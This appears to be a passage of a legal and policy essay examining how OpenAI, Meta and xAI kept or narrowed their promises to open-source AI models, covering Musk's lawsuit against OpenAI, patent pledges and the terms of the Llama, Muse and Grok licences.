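The wording of OpenAI's launch announcement seems to have changed. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the day after the launch, quotes the founders' hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's page, the sentence now ends "as possible". If the magazine copied it correctly, the founders had allowed themselves an exception for safety from the start, and the current page makes their promise look broader than it was.

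The certificate of incorporation, a more formal document that OpenAI filed in Delaware that month, declared that the technology would benefit the public and that OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". A lawyer could find a way out of that clause in each of the phrases "seek", "for the public benefit" and "when applicable". According to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), the company amended the certificate in April 2020 to promise instead that it would "seek to distribute" the technology. A company that sells access to a program can plausibly claim to be distributing it.

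OpenAI's founders originally favored openness because they feared that Google's subsidiary DeepMind would be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Fortune (2025) reported that they planned to open-source OpenAI's technology so that no single company could control it.

### "Less open" within a month

Some of the founders never expected the openness to last. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science. He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy for now, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI published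 the exchange in March 2024, shortly after Musk first sued.

Sutskever's reason resembles the inducement Contreras found behind most patent pledges, except that OpenAI wanted to attract researchers instead of customers. A researcher who turned down a better-paid job because of the 2015 announcement might have had a stronger claim of reliance than any donor. Moderna printed its reservations below its promise, where a careful reader could find them, but OpenAI's recruits and the public could not read Sutskever's email.

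OpenAI gave the public a similar warning in its April 2018 Charter, which set out its principles for developing AGI. It expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing over time, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The Charter did not mention commercial reasons for publishing less, although OpenAI decided to create a for-profit subsidiary that same year.

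### GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI first acted on that warning in February 2019 with GPT-2, a program that continued any text a user gave it. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. In August, two graduate students built and released their own version of about the same size. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and the full model in November, reporting that it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far.

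OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2. From June 2020 developers could apply to use it through OpenAI's servers, and in September Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the underlying model. OpenAI said it was selling access because the income would pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run so large a model, and it could cut off anyone who misused the model. When it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI also stopped publishing basic facts such as the model's size and training method, citing competition as well as safety.

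OpenAI needed money. At its launch, it announced that funders had committed $1 billion, but it later reported receiving about $133.2 million in charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020. Training larger models required far more computing power than that would buy. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the for-profit subsidiary in July 2019, and investors like Microsoft expected a return.

Critics concluded that OpenAI had changed its position because of the money. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, argued in court that OpenAI gave up its commitments to open-sourcing and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023 and instead "enriched investors and insiders" (Michigan Public (2026)).

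The date is too late, since OpenAI had kept GPT-3 closed three years earlier. The 2016 email also counts against the simplest version of this criticism, because Sutskever was already planning to share less when OpenAI had no product and no investors. But safety does not explain everything OpenAI later withheld. Publishing GPT-4's weights would have let anyone misuse the model beyond OpenAI's control, but publishing its parameter count would mainly have helped rival laboratories. By 2023 competition was probably at least as important a reason as safety, and OpenAI itself cited it.

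### Musk's donations and the missing agreement

Musk co-chaired OpenAI with Altman until he left the board in February 2018. He had donated about $38 million according to the figure used at trial, though a 2025 court order put the total at more than $44 million. He sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June, and sued again in federal court in August. By then he owned a competitor, xAI.

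Musk first relied on what he called a "founding agreement", under which OpenAI would remain a non-profit and keep its technology open except for safety reasons. No signed document contained it. The court dismissed his claim for breach of an express contract, and in October 2025 he dropped his claim that the parties' conduct had created an implied contract.

Musk's remaining argument was that his gifts had created a charitable trust. He asked the court to stop OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company until the trial. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered whether he was likely to win on the trust argument in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). His evidence was mainly emails. In September 2017, for instance, he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it made a firm commitment to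 stay a non-profit, and Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

Gonzalez Rogers found the emails "highly suggestive" but insufficient, and called Musk's chance of proving his case "a toss-up". She refused the injunction and noted evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself.

The emails gave even less support for a promise of openness. In the passages that Gonzalez Rogers quoted, the founders discussed OpenAI's non-profit status, its rivalry with DeepMind and the danger of one company controlling AI, but nobody promised to publish code or models. The closest was Musk's statement in April 2016 that the founders had created OpenAI to ensure that the power of AI was "widely distributed". Three months earlier, however, he had replied "Yup" when Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer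 to building AI.

### Whose conditions were they?

OpenAI replied that Musk's money had come without conditions. It argued that a gift for a specific purpose can create a trust, but that a gift for a charity's general purposes does not, according to the legal treatise Musk relied on. Its tax filings reported no restricted donations, and Musk had not objected to the filings. The conditions he now described were the same commitments OpenAI had made to everyone in its certificate and Charter.

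If that argument is right, a charity's public promises are harder for a donor to enforce than its private ones. Suppose a donor gives money to a non-profit laboratory after reading on its website that it will publish all its designs. Because the laboratory has already promised what she wants, she attaches no condition of her own, and so she has no trust to enforce. She would be in a much better position to enforce the promise if she had insisted on the same words in a signed letter.

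The public promise would still have some value, because a charity must use its assets for the purposes in its founding documents. OpenAI itself cited a 1953 California Supreme Court ruling to that effect, but argued that enforcing those purposes is normally the state attorney general's job. Musk had asked the attorney general for permission to sue on the state's behalf, but the attorney general refused.

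OpenAI's other objection was that Musk had not given it the money directly. He had donated to accounts at Vanguard and Fidelity, where the sponsor takes legal control of a gift and the donor can only advise on where it goes. He had also donated to YC, which could receive tax-deductible gifts for young projects. Those organisations then paid OpenAI. On this view, Musk gave up any right to complain when he took the tax deduction.

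In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers rejected that objection and sent the case to a jury. She wrote that refusing to hear donors who used intermediaries would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts". She called the evidence unclear but noted that Musk claimed to have attached two terms to his gifts, "that OpenAI be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). She also cited a private 2017 note in which Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, wrote that if OpenAI became a for-profit within three months, "then it was a lie".

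By the eve of the trial, only the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment remained for the first phase (Fortune, 2026). Both sides argued much more about who controlled and profited from OpenAI than about what it had published. Molo compared OpenAI's for-profit arm to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers answered that the non-profit held a stake worth roughly $200 billion, which made it one of the best-funded charities in the world (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

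### Too late

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the time limit for suing was three years.

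Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, so anything he had known before August 2021 was a problem for him. In its 2025 filing, OpenAI had argued that by his own testimony he was suspicious in September 2017. In March 2019 Altman sent him a draft press release about the for-profit subsidiary, and Musk asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the subsidiary.

Musk would have had the same trouble with a claim based only on openness. When Microsoft obtained its exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020, he wrote on Twitter that this seemed like the opposite of open. That was almost four years before he filed the federal case.

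This kind of time limit favours a company that retreats gradually. OpenAI warned in 2018 that it would publish less, delayed one model in 2019, amended its certificate and kept another model closed in 2020, and stopped fully describing its models in 2023. A donor who sued after the first step would have had little to complain about, and one who waited until the last step might have been too late. Qt's owner, by contrast, must publish a free version within a set period after each release, so users can tell when it has broken its promise.

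### What nobody decided

The verdict form began with questions about the time limits, and The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors answered only those. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether openness was one of its terms or whether OpenAI broke it. "There's no finding on breach of charitable trust," Molo told the Daily Journal, adding that he thought the evidence strongly favoured his client.

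It is also unclear what "seek to open source" required. A court might have read it as a duty to consider releasing each model and to have a charitable reason for refusing. Or it might have read "when applicable" as leaving the decision entirely to OpenAI's board. I expect most judges would prefer the second reading, because they are reluctant to make decisions for a research laboratory. But a regulator could still argue that OpenAI must use money it raised before April 2020 as the old certificate promised.

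Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the trial, on competition law (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*). Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle because the jury had decided a question of fact on substantial evidence. According to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, an appeal would probably be limited to when a reasonable person should have realised that OpenAI had changed.

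Even if Musk had won everything he sought, OpenAI might not have opened any of its technology. By the time of the trial he wanted damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, Altman's removal from the board, and an end to the for-profit structure. A non-profit OpenAI whose managers held the same views on safety could still have kept every model closed.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, reviewed its restructuring and did not face Musk's problems of standing and timing. The restructuring, completed in October 2025, turned OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. It gave Microsoft a stake of about 27%.

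Both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the plan after OpenAI accepted conditions. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general notice of major changes to its governance.

These conditions concern control and safety. They let a safety committee of the non-profit halt a release, but they don't require OpenAI to publish research or release a model, or give anyone the power to demand a release. The attorneys general were best placed to revive the old clause about open source, but they apparently used their bargaining power for other things. That is understandable, because the clause was vague, OpenAI had replaced it five years earlier, and many people worried about AI safety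 would not want a regulator to force the release of a powerful model.

### Patents for people who do no harm

In 2015, OpenAI promised to share any patents with the world. In 2024, it pledged to use them only defensively, as long as others did not take legal action against it or harm it.

Lenarczyk and Aboy (2025), in *OpenAI's patent pledge*, tested this wording against the High Court's reasoning about Moderna. They found that the broad conditions on behaviour and the lack of a clear time frame make the pledge harder to enforce and harder for others to rely on. They also recognised that the vagueness gives OpenAI the flexibility to respond to threats it cannot yet foresee.

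The condition about legal action is much like IBM's in 2005. The condition about harm is closer to Tesla's "good faith". Harm plainly includes a hacker stealing OpenAI's data, but in the ordinary sense of the word it also includes a competitor taking its customers, and competitors are the most likely to need protection from its patents. A court would probably hesitate to treat fair competition as harm, since the pledge would then protect hardly anyone, but a start-up could not be sure of that before spending its money.

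The meaning of "defensively" is also unclear. It might mean that OpenAI will use its patents only to countersue, but the conditions suggest that OpenAI could sue first if it thought someone had harmed it in another way, and still call the lawsuit defensive.

The pledge also has no end date, so users could not argue, as Pfizer and BioNTech did, that the company had promised to keep its pledge until a particular event. Under the High Court's reasoning, OpenAI could withdraw its consent to future use at any time.

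### gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. It had published the speech-recognition model Whisper in 2022, but for more than five years it had not released the weights of GPT-3 or its successors, the models that developers most wanted.

Competition helps explain the change. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that could work through difficult problems step by step. Within days, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source, though he added that not everyone at the company agreed and that the issue was not its highest priority. Rivals' open models had reduced what OpenAI could gain by withholding a model of similar ability, much as the public genome project reduced the value of Celera's data.

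OpenAI released gpt-oss under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users irrevocable permission to use any OpenAI patents that the released work itself would infringe. Users lose that permission only if they bring a patent lawsuit over the work. These rights are firmer than those in the 2024 pledge and carry no condition about harm.

The release was still limited. OpenAI did not publish the training data, and two days later it launched GPT-5, a more capable model, without releasing its weights. In October 2025 it added gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that sort text according to a safety policy the user writes.

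OpenAI narrowed its 2015 promises on research and patents. It still publishes some research and some models, but it keeps its leading models closed and has attached conditions to a patent promise that originally had none. In 2020, it amended its certificate and withdrew the aim of open-sourcing its technology. Releasing gpt-oss did not restore that aim.

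## Meta: open, closed and partly open models

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, gave AI models away for business reasons that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained in public. Unlike OpenAI, it had no charitable purpose to fulfill. Meta closed its best model in April 2026 and opened a version of a later one in October.

| Model | Released | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama family | From February 2023 | Open, under Meta's own licences |
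| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | Closed at first; Meta opened a version on 15 October as Muse Spark Open |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Open, under Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September 2026 | Undecided at release |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Closed |

### Llama and the case for giving it away

Meta launched Llama, its family of language models, in February 2023, according to *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026). At first, only approved researchers could get the weights. That July, Meta released Llama 2 under its own licence, which let businesses use the model too.

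Zuckerberg gave his reasons in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He hoped that outside developers would improve Llama and the tools around it until it became an industry standard, as Linux had. Meta would then not depend on a competitor's AI the way its apps depended on Apple's rules for the iPhone. He added that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue because Meta, unlike the makers of closed models, did not rely on selling access to its models.

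The essay did not commit Meta to releasing any particular future model, though it made openness sound like a settled policy. The argument about revenue would no longer apply if Meta started charging for access. Zuckerberg had also already made an exception for safety in an April 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, where he said Meta would not release a model if its abilities changed so much that releasing it seemed irresponsible.

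That exception became more prominent on 30 July 2025, when Zuckerberg published an essay on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. MacDailyNews' *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg* (2025) described the essay as a vision of AI that would expand what individuals could do. Zuckerberg still wanted to share the benefits widely, but he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Like OpenAI's 2018 Charter, the essay cited safety, not money, as the reason for possibly sharing less.

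### Why Meta closed Muse Spark

Eight months later Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, without releasing the weights. Quartz reported that the company was considering giving selected partners access through its servers and hoped to open future versions. Zuckerberg wrote on Meta's social network Threads that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). He did not say which models would be open source or when Meta would release them.

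Meta had benefited from other companies' openness. Quartz reported that Muse Spark's training data drew on openly available models, including Alibaba's Qwen and others from OpenAI and Google. Celera had similarly used the public project's data to fill gaps in a genome it was selling.

In October 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that Meta generally kept its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

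Some evidence supports the security part. A company can cut off people who misuse a model only if it controls access, as OpenAI argued when it kept GPT-3 closed. Before opening a version of Muse Spark, Meta gave it extra safety training so that it would hold up without the guardrails of Meta's own services (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*). The model may therefore not have been ready for release in April. The performance part is harder to interpret, since a model's abilities can make it both more dangerous to release and more profitable to keep closed.

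Meta also had financial reasons to keep Muse Spark closed. Quartz put Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 at $115 billion to $135 billion, mainly for infrastructure, and Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* noted that US technology companies were under pressure to show that such spending would pay off. Llama had given Meta influence among developers, but Nolan pointed out that rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. Meta's shares rose 6% after it announced Muse Spark, though investors may have cared more about Meta having a competitive model again than about the closed weights.

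Meta may also have closed Muse Spark because Llama had disappointed. Ars Technica described Llama's reception among users and in independent rankings as "middling", and *Life After Llama* noted that Muse Spark was Meta's first new model in a year. If Llama was not winning over enough developers, Meta had less reason to keep giving models away. But Nolan later suggested that Meta returned to openness partly to regain momentum after its models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If being behind could lead Meta either to open its models or to close them, it does little to explain why the company closed Muse Spark.

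The financial explanation is stronger, because Meta's business had changed since 2024. By August 2026 Zuckerberg was planning paid versions of Meta's AI tools, with an auction to set the price of computing power, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Once Meta sold access to its models, free copies could take away customers.

### The promise of 10 August

Zuckerberg announced the return to openness in another essay, writing that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", as quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. The word "some" left Meta free to choose which ones. But on the same day, Meta promised more specifically to open the weights of "a version of" Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. It also released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop.

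The promise covered Muse Spark 1.2, then the most advanced model Meta had on the market. Zuckerberg presented openness as a way to prevent a few companies from controlling AI and to compete with Chinese developers, whose open models were close behind the best American ones. Nolan thought Meta also wanted to reassure investors and to have an argument for government support. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* gave the more commercial explanation that running AI models had become much more expensive and companies wanted more control over the ones they used. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) described the announcement as one more change of direction in a struggling strategy.

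On 2 September Meta released Muse Spark 1.3. Wang called it Meta's biggest jump in performance yet and said it was ahead of any current Chinese model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had not decided whether to publish the new model's weights but still planned to publish those of version 1.2.

Meta kept the promise on 15 October, a little over nine weeks after making it. It called the model Muse Spark Open, but *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post from the project behind the widely used AI programming tool PyTorch, identifies it as the promised version. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

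By then Meta had two newer, more capable models, version 1.3 and Muse Wonder. It had launched Muse Wonder shortly before and was keeping it closed. Keeping the promise therefore meant giving up less than it would have two months earlier, when Meta made it. Even so, the model Meta gave away was valuable. In Meta's own benchmark table, Muse Spark Open scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of AI agents, about twice as much as two leading American open models. It scored lower than the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a coding test, 76.4 to 85, but did better than every listed rival at choosing and using software tools.

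Zuckerberg had also promised that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases met them. In its October announcement, Meta said that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds in the company's safety framework, but it did not mention a review by the board. Zuckerberg's promise gives the board a role in checking that releases are safe, but no power to require Meta to release a model it would rather keep.

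### The Llama licence, clause by clause

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) gives users a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use, copy, change and pass on the model. Most people and businesses can build products with it for free, but the agreement sets several conditions.

The Llama 3.2 license requires a company to get separate permission from Meta if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release. Meta can refuse for any reason. The clause affects only a few of the world's largest technology companies, which are the ones most able to compete with Meta. Only that month's user count matters, so a start-up that later grew past 700 million users would keep its rights to that version.

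Meta gets advertising in return for releasing Llama's weights. Anyone who distributes Llama or a product containing it must prominently display "Built with Llama". A developer who uses Llama, or the text it produces, to improve another model must begin that model's name with "Llama" if they distribute it.

Meta's licence requires users to follow an acceptable use policy, which Meta keeps on a separate web page. The licence makes that policy part of the agreement but does not tie it to a dated version, so a user and Meta could dispute whether a later change to the page applies to a product already on sale.

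Users lose their licence if they sue Meta, or anyone else, claiming that Llama or its output infringes their intellectual property. For example, a newspaper that uses Llama to summarise its archive would lose the right to use it on the day it sued Meta for copyright infringement for training the model on its articles. Like IBM's clause for open-source developers, this one protects other users as well as the company that wrote it. But it makes the licence less useful to publishers and artists, who are among the people most likely to have a claim.

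**Termination.** Meta can end the licence if a user breaks any of its terms, and the user must then delete the model. The licence has no end date, but Meta does not call it perpetual or irrevocable, so users and Meta could dispute whether Meta can withdraw it, as with Dungeons & Dragons. Meta's users are in a better position than Dungeons & Dragons licensees because the licence continues until someone ends it under its own terms, and those terms give Meta no general right to cancel. A California court would hear any dispute, and it would probably not let Meta withdraw the licence from a user who had followed the terms.

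Llama users also have a stronger argument that they have a contract than Pfizer and BioNTech had, because they accept the licence by clicking a button or using the model and take on duties in return. If Ana Ruiz had built pump-design software on Llama 3.2, she could point to the licence without having to prove that she relied on one of Zuckerberg's essays. The licence would not give her any right to Muse Spark or to another version of Llama.

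### A stricter rule for hosting companies

Meta released Muse Spark Open under a new Muse Model License "with limited commercial terms" and said the licence would let many developers use the model for free. Riley reported that developers pay nothing to adapt the model or include it in their own software. But a company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. The licence also prohibits military and critical-infrastructure uses and requires products to carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open".

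The Llama 3.2 licence excluded very large companies, but a successful start-up could reach the new threshold of $20 million. The new threshold also appears to work differently, because a hosting company can cross it as it grows. Elastic, Redis and HashiCorp had adopted similar restrictions to stop others from selling their software as a service.

The rule matters even to people who never sell hosting, because few can run the model themselves. Meta demonstrated the model on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, which together needed about a terabyte of memory. Most small businesses would find it easier to pay a hosting company, and Meta named seven that offered the model on the first day. If Meta's terms became expensive for large hosts, the hosts' customers would probably pay more. Customers with the right equipment could instead download the weights, which they could not do with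 a closed model.

Muse Glimmer has none of these restrictions, because Meta released it under Apache 2.0. Its users, like those of OpenAI's gpt-oss, have an irrevocable licence and can sell access to the model without permission. Meta therefore gave its most generous terms to the smaller, less valuable model.

### Why critics say this is not open source

Since 2023, the Open Source Initiative has rejected Meta's description of Llama as open source. Under the initiative's definition, an open source licence cannot discriminate against any person or group, or restrict what people use a program for. The Llama 3.2 licence breaks the first rule by excluding companies with more than 700 million users, and its acceptable use policy breaks the second. On Riley's account of the terms, Muse Spark Open would not meet the definition either, because of its hosting threshold and ban on military use.

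Critics also object to what Meta leaves out of its releases. A programmer with a program's source code can see how it works and rebuild it. Someone with only a model's weights can run and adjust the model, but cannot check what data Meta trained it on or recreate it from scratch. TechCentral.ie's *Zuckerberg puts quest for superintelligence at centre of personal vision* (2026) made a similar distinction between open-weight models and "truly open source software". By this standard, an Apache licence alone would not make even Muse Glimmer open source.

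Meta has argued that older definitions of open source do not fit AI. The argument is reasonable for training data, which can include material that a developer has no right to republish. But it does not justify the limits on users, since a company can license an AI model's weights to everyone, as Meta did with Glimmer. Meta's wording has also become more careful. Zuckerberg promised "open source models" in August, while the October announcement called Muse Spark Open an "open-weight model".

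The label "open source" can have legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, and Kitson wrote that Meta's strategy fits that exemption. But Constantin explained that a model loses the exemption, whatever its licence, if regulators classify it as a systemic risk. Muse Spark Open is capable enough that this could well happen. Even if it doesn't, Meta would have to persuade regulators that a licence with a revenue threshold and banned uses is open source.

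The dispute makes little practical difference to most users when they download a model. It matters more when they make plans, because people who read "open source" may assume that they can use the model for anything, sell it as a service and keep those rights if their company grows. They need to check these assumptions against Meta's licences.

### A policy, an intention and a named model

Meta did not keep to the policy in the 2024 essay. Zuckerberg could reply that he had always allowed for an exception on safety grounds and had repeated it in 2025. But an exception for unusual dangers is narrower than Wang's general practice of keeping the most advanced models closed unless the company decides otherwise. Zuckerberg's recent remarks are also hard to reconcile with that practice. According to Kitson, he suggested on the *Sources* podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep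 their most powerful models secret, shortly before Meta did the same with Muse Wonder.

In April 2026 Meta expressed only a general intention to open some later models. A single small release several years later would have fulfilled it, and nobody could have shown at any point before then that Meta had failed. Muse Glimmer, released four months after the April statement, was enough to fulfill it.

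The August promise was easier to check because it named a model. It still left Meta some room, since "a version of" Muse Spark 1.2 could have meant a much weaker one, and "coming weeks" set no date. Nine weeks stretches that phrase. In the August wording that Axios and Fox Business reported, Meta also did not mention that large hosting companies would need its permission. But it had promised open weights for this model, not an open-source licence, and anyone can now download the weights.

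Meta narrowed its 2024 policy to cover some of its models but not the most capable ones. It followed through on both the general intention it expressed in April 2026 and its August promise to open Muse Spark 1.2. It has made no promise about Muse Wonder, so keeping that model closed does not break one.

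## xAI and Google DeepMind: promises with a date

xAI and Google DeepMind set themselves clearer deadlines than Meta's "coming weeks" for Muse Spark 1.2. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok and is now part of SpaceX, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models*. In August 2025 Musk said that xAI would open-source its Grok 3 model in about six months. Google DeepMind promised in May 2024 to release AlphaFold 3 within six months. AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules, such as drugs.

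The table also includes two promises Musk made about X, the social network formerly called Twitter.

| | Promised for | Released | Delay | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 1 | March 2024 | 17 March 2024 | None | Apache 2.0 |
| AlphaFold 3 | November 2024 | 11 November 2024 | None | Non-commercial use only, with weights for academics on request |
| Grok 2.5 | August 2025 | August 2025 | Under three weeks | xAI's own licence, which xAI can revoke |
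| X's feed algorithm | January 2026 | Late January 2026 | Under two weeks | Apache 2.0 |
| Grok 3 | February 2026 | Apparently not released | More than nine months so far | None |
| All of X's code | August 2026 | Apparently not released | More than three months so far | None announced |

### From Grok 1 to Grok 3

Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024. In March, he announced that xAI would open-source Grok. The company released the model six days later, according to It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source*. Verdict linked the release to Musk's complaint that OpenAI had become a closed company run for maximum profit. Releasing Grok quickly made it harder to accuse him of the same thing.

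xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) describes a "raw base model" with 314 billion parameters. xAI had finished pre-training it in October 2023 and had not tuned it for conversation, so it differed from the chatbot users knew from X. xAI also left out the training data and the model's connection to live information. But the Apache licence let anyone tune the model and sell the result.

In August 2025 xAI published the weights of a second model. In *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, Jiang connected the release with China's lead in freely available models and OpenAI's release of gpt-oss earlier that month. Musk, in a post, called the model Grok 2.5 and "our best model last year". He added that Grok 3 "will be made open source in about 6 months", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*.

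The release was therefore due in February 2026. Early that month, a user asked Musk about making Grok 3 openly available, and he answered "Yes". He was only repeating the pledge, though TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open-source Grok 3 model* (2026) reported that his answer fulfilled it.

In mid-July, It's FOSS found no sign of Grok 3 on Hugging Face, where xAI had published its previous model, Grok 2.5. xAI does not appear to have published Grok 3 since. In September, the company's GitHub account, now named SpaceXAI, listed nine projects, and the only model among them was Grok 1. The GitHub list is weaker evidence, because xAI never put Grok 2.5 there either.

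### A licence that xAI can revoke

The licence for Grok 2.5, the xAI Community License Agreement (xAI, 2025), is much more restrictive than Apache 2.0. It allows research and non-commercial use, but businesses may use the model only if they and their affiliates follow xAI's acceptable use policy, which among other things forbids them to "harm people or property". Anyone who distributes the model or a product containing it must display "Powered by xAI".

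The agreement calls the permission "revocable", so xAI has explicitly reserved the right to withdraw it, whereas the Open Game License and Meta's Llama licence left that right open to dispute. If Ana Ruiz built her pump-design software on this model, xAI could end her permission even if she had followed every term. She could argue estoppel, but xAI would answer that nobody can reasonably rely on a permission labelled revocable. The licence also limits xAI's liability to $100.

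Users may not train or improve other general-purpose AI models with Grok 2.5 or its output. An AI engineer quoted by Deccan Chronicle called such terms "anti-competitive". The agreement is also confusing, because under a later clause it places no restrictions on how people use the model's output. If a start-up wanted to train its own chatbot on Grok's answers, both it and xAI could find support in the agreement.

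The published terms are dated 4 November 2025, more than two months after xAI released the model. Anyone who downloaded the weights in August therefore had reason to keep a copy of the terms that applied then.

Musk had promised to make the model open source, but this licence, like Llama's, is too restrictive to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* also records that xAI published no training code or information about the training data. Musk's promise gave a date but did not specify terms, so xAI could deliver nearly on time and still give users less than they expected. A company short of time may even prefer restricting the licence to missing the date, because a lawyer can draft the restrictions quickly and a missed date is easy to notice.

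### What an old model costs to give away

A company loses much less by openly releasing an old model than a current one. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a month from its newest model and $1 million from one it replaced a year ago. If free copies took a fifth of each model's customers, opening the new model would cost $20 million a month, and opening the old one would cost $200,000. Rivals would also learn less from the old model, unless the developer still used the same methods in its newer models.

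Publishing an old model can take little work. On its Hugging Face page for *Grok 2*, which it calls Grok 2.5 elsewhere, xAI warns of errors during the download and advises users to keep trying.

The public also gets less from the release. Grok 2.5 takes up about 500 gigabytes and needs eight specialised processors, each with more than 40 gigabytes of memory, so few people can run it at home. A hosting company could run it for them, but the model's Hugging Face page listed none that did. On the page, 92 users had asked for one. The page recorded 7,813 downloads in a month, a modest number for a model from a leading developer.

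Grok 3 would be more useful, but its value is falling quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025. If it was among the best closed models at launch, and the gap was similar then, free models of the same quality would have arrived by that summer, before Musk made his promise. By February 2026, Grok 3 would have been about eight months behind the best free alternatives. Researchers might still want it, perhaps to study how xAI's models have changed, but few businesses would switch to it.

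Fear of losing sales therefore doesn't easily explain xAI's failure to release Grok 3. By June 2026 the company was testing Grok 4.5, built on a new model with 1.5 trillion parameters, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. Perhaps the newer models still shared something with Grok 3 that xAI wanted to protect. Or xAI may have given the release little priority because so few customers were waiting for it.

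Some companies have good reasons to open a current model. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because it lacked the computing power to meet demand. It still planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explained that this could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own computers and help the company compete with American developers. Moonshot also had little to lose if others served the customers it was turning away.

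### Grok Build and the rest of X

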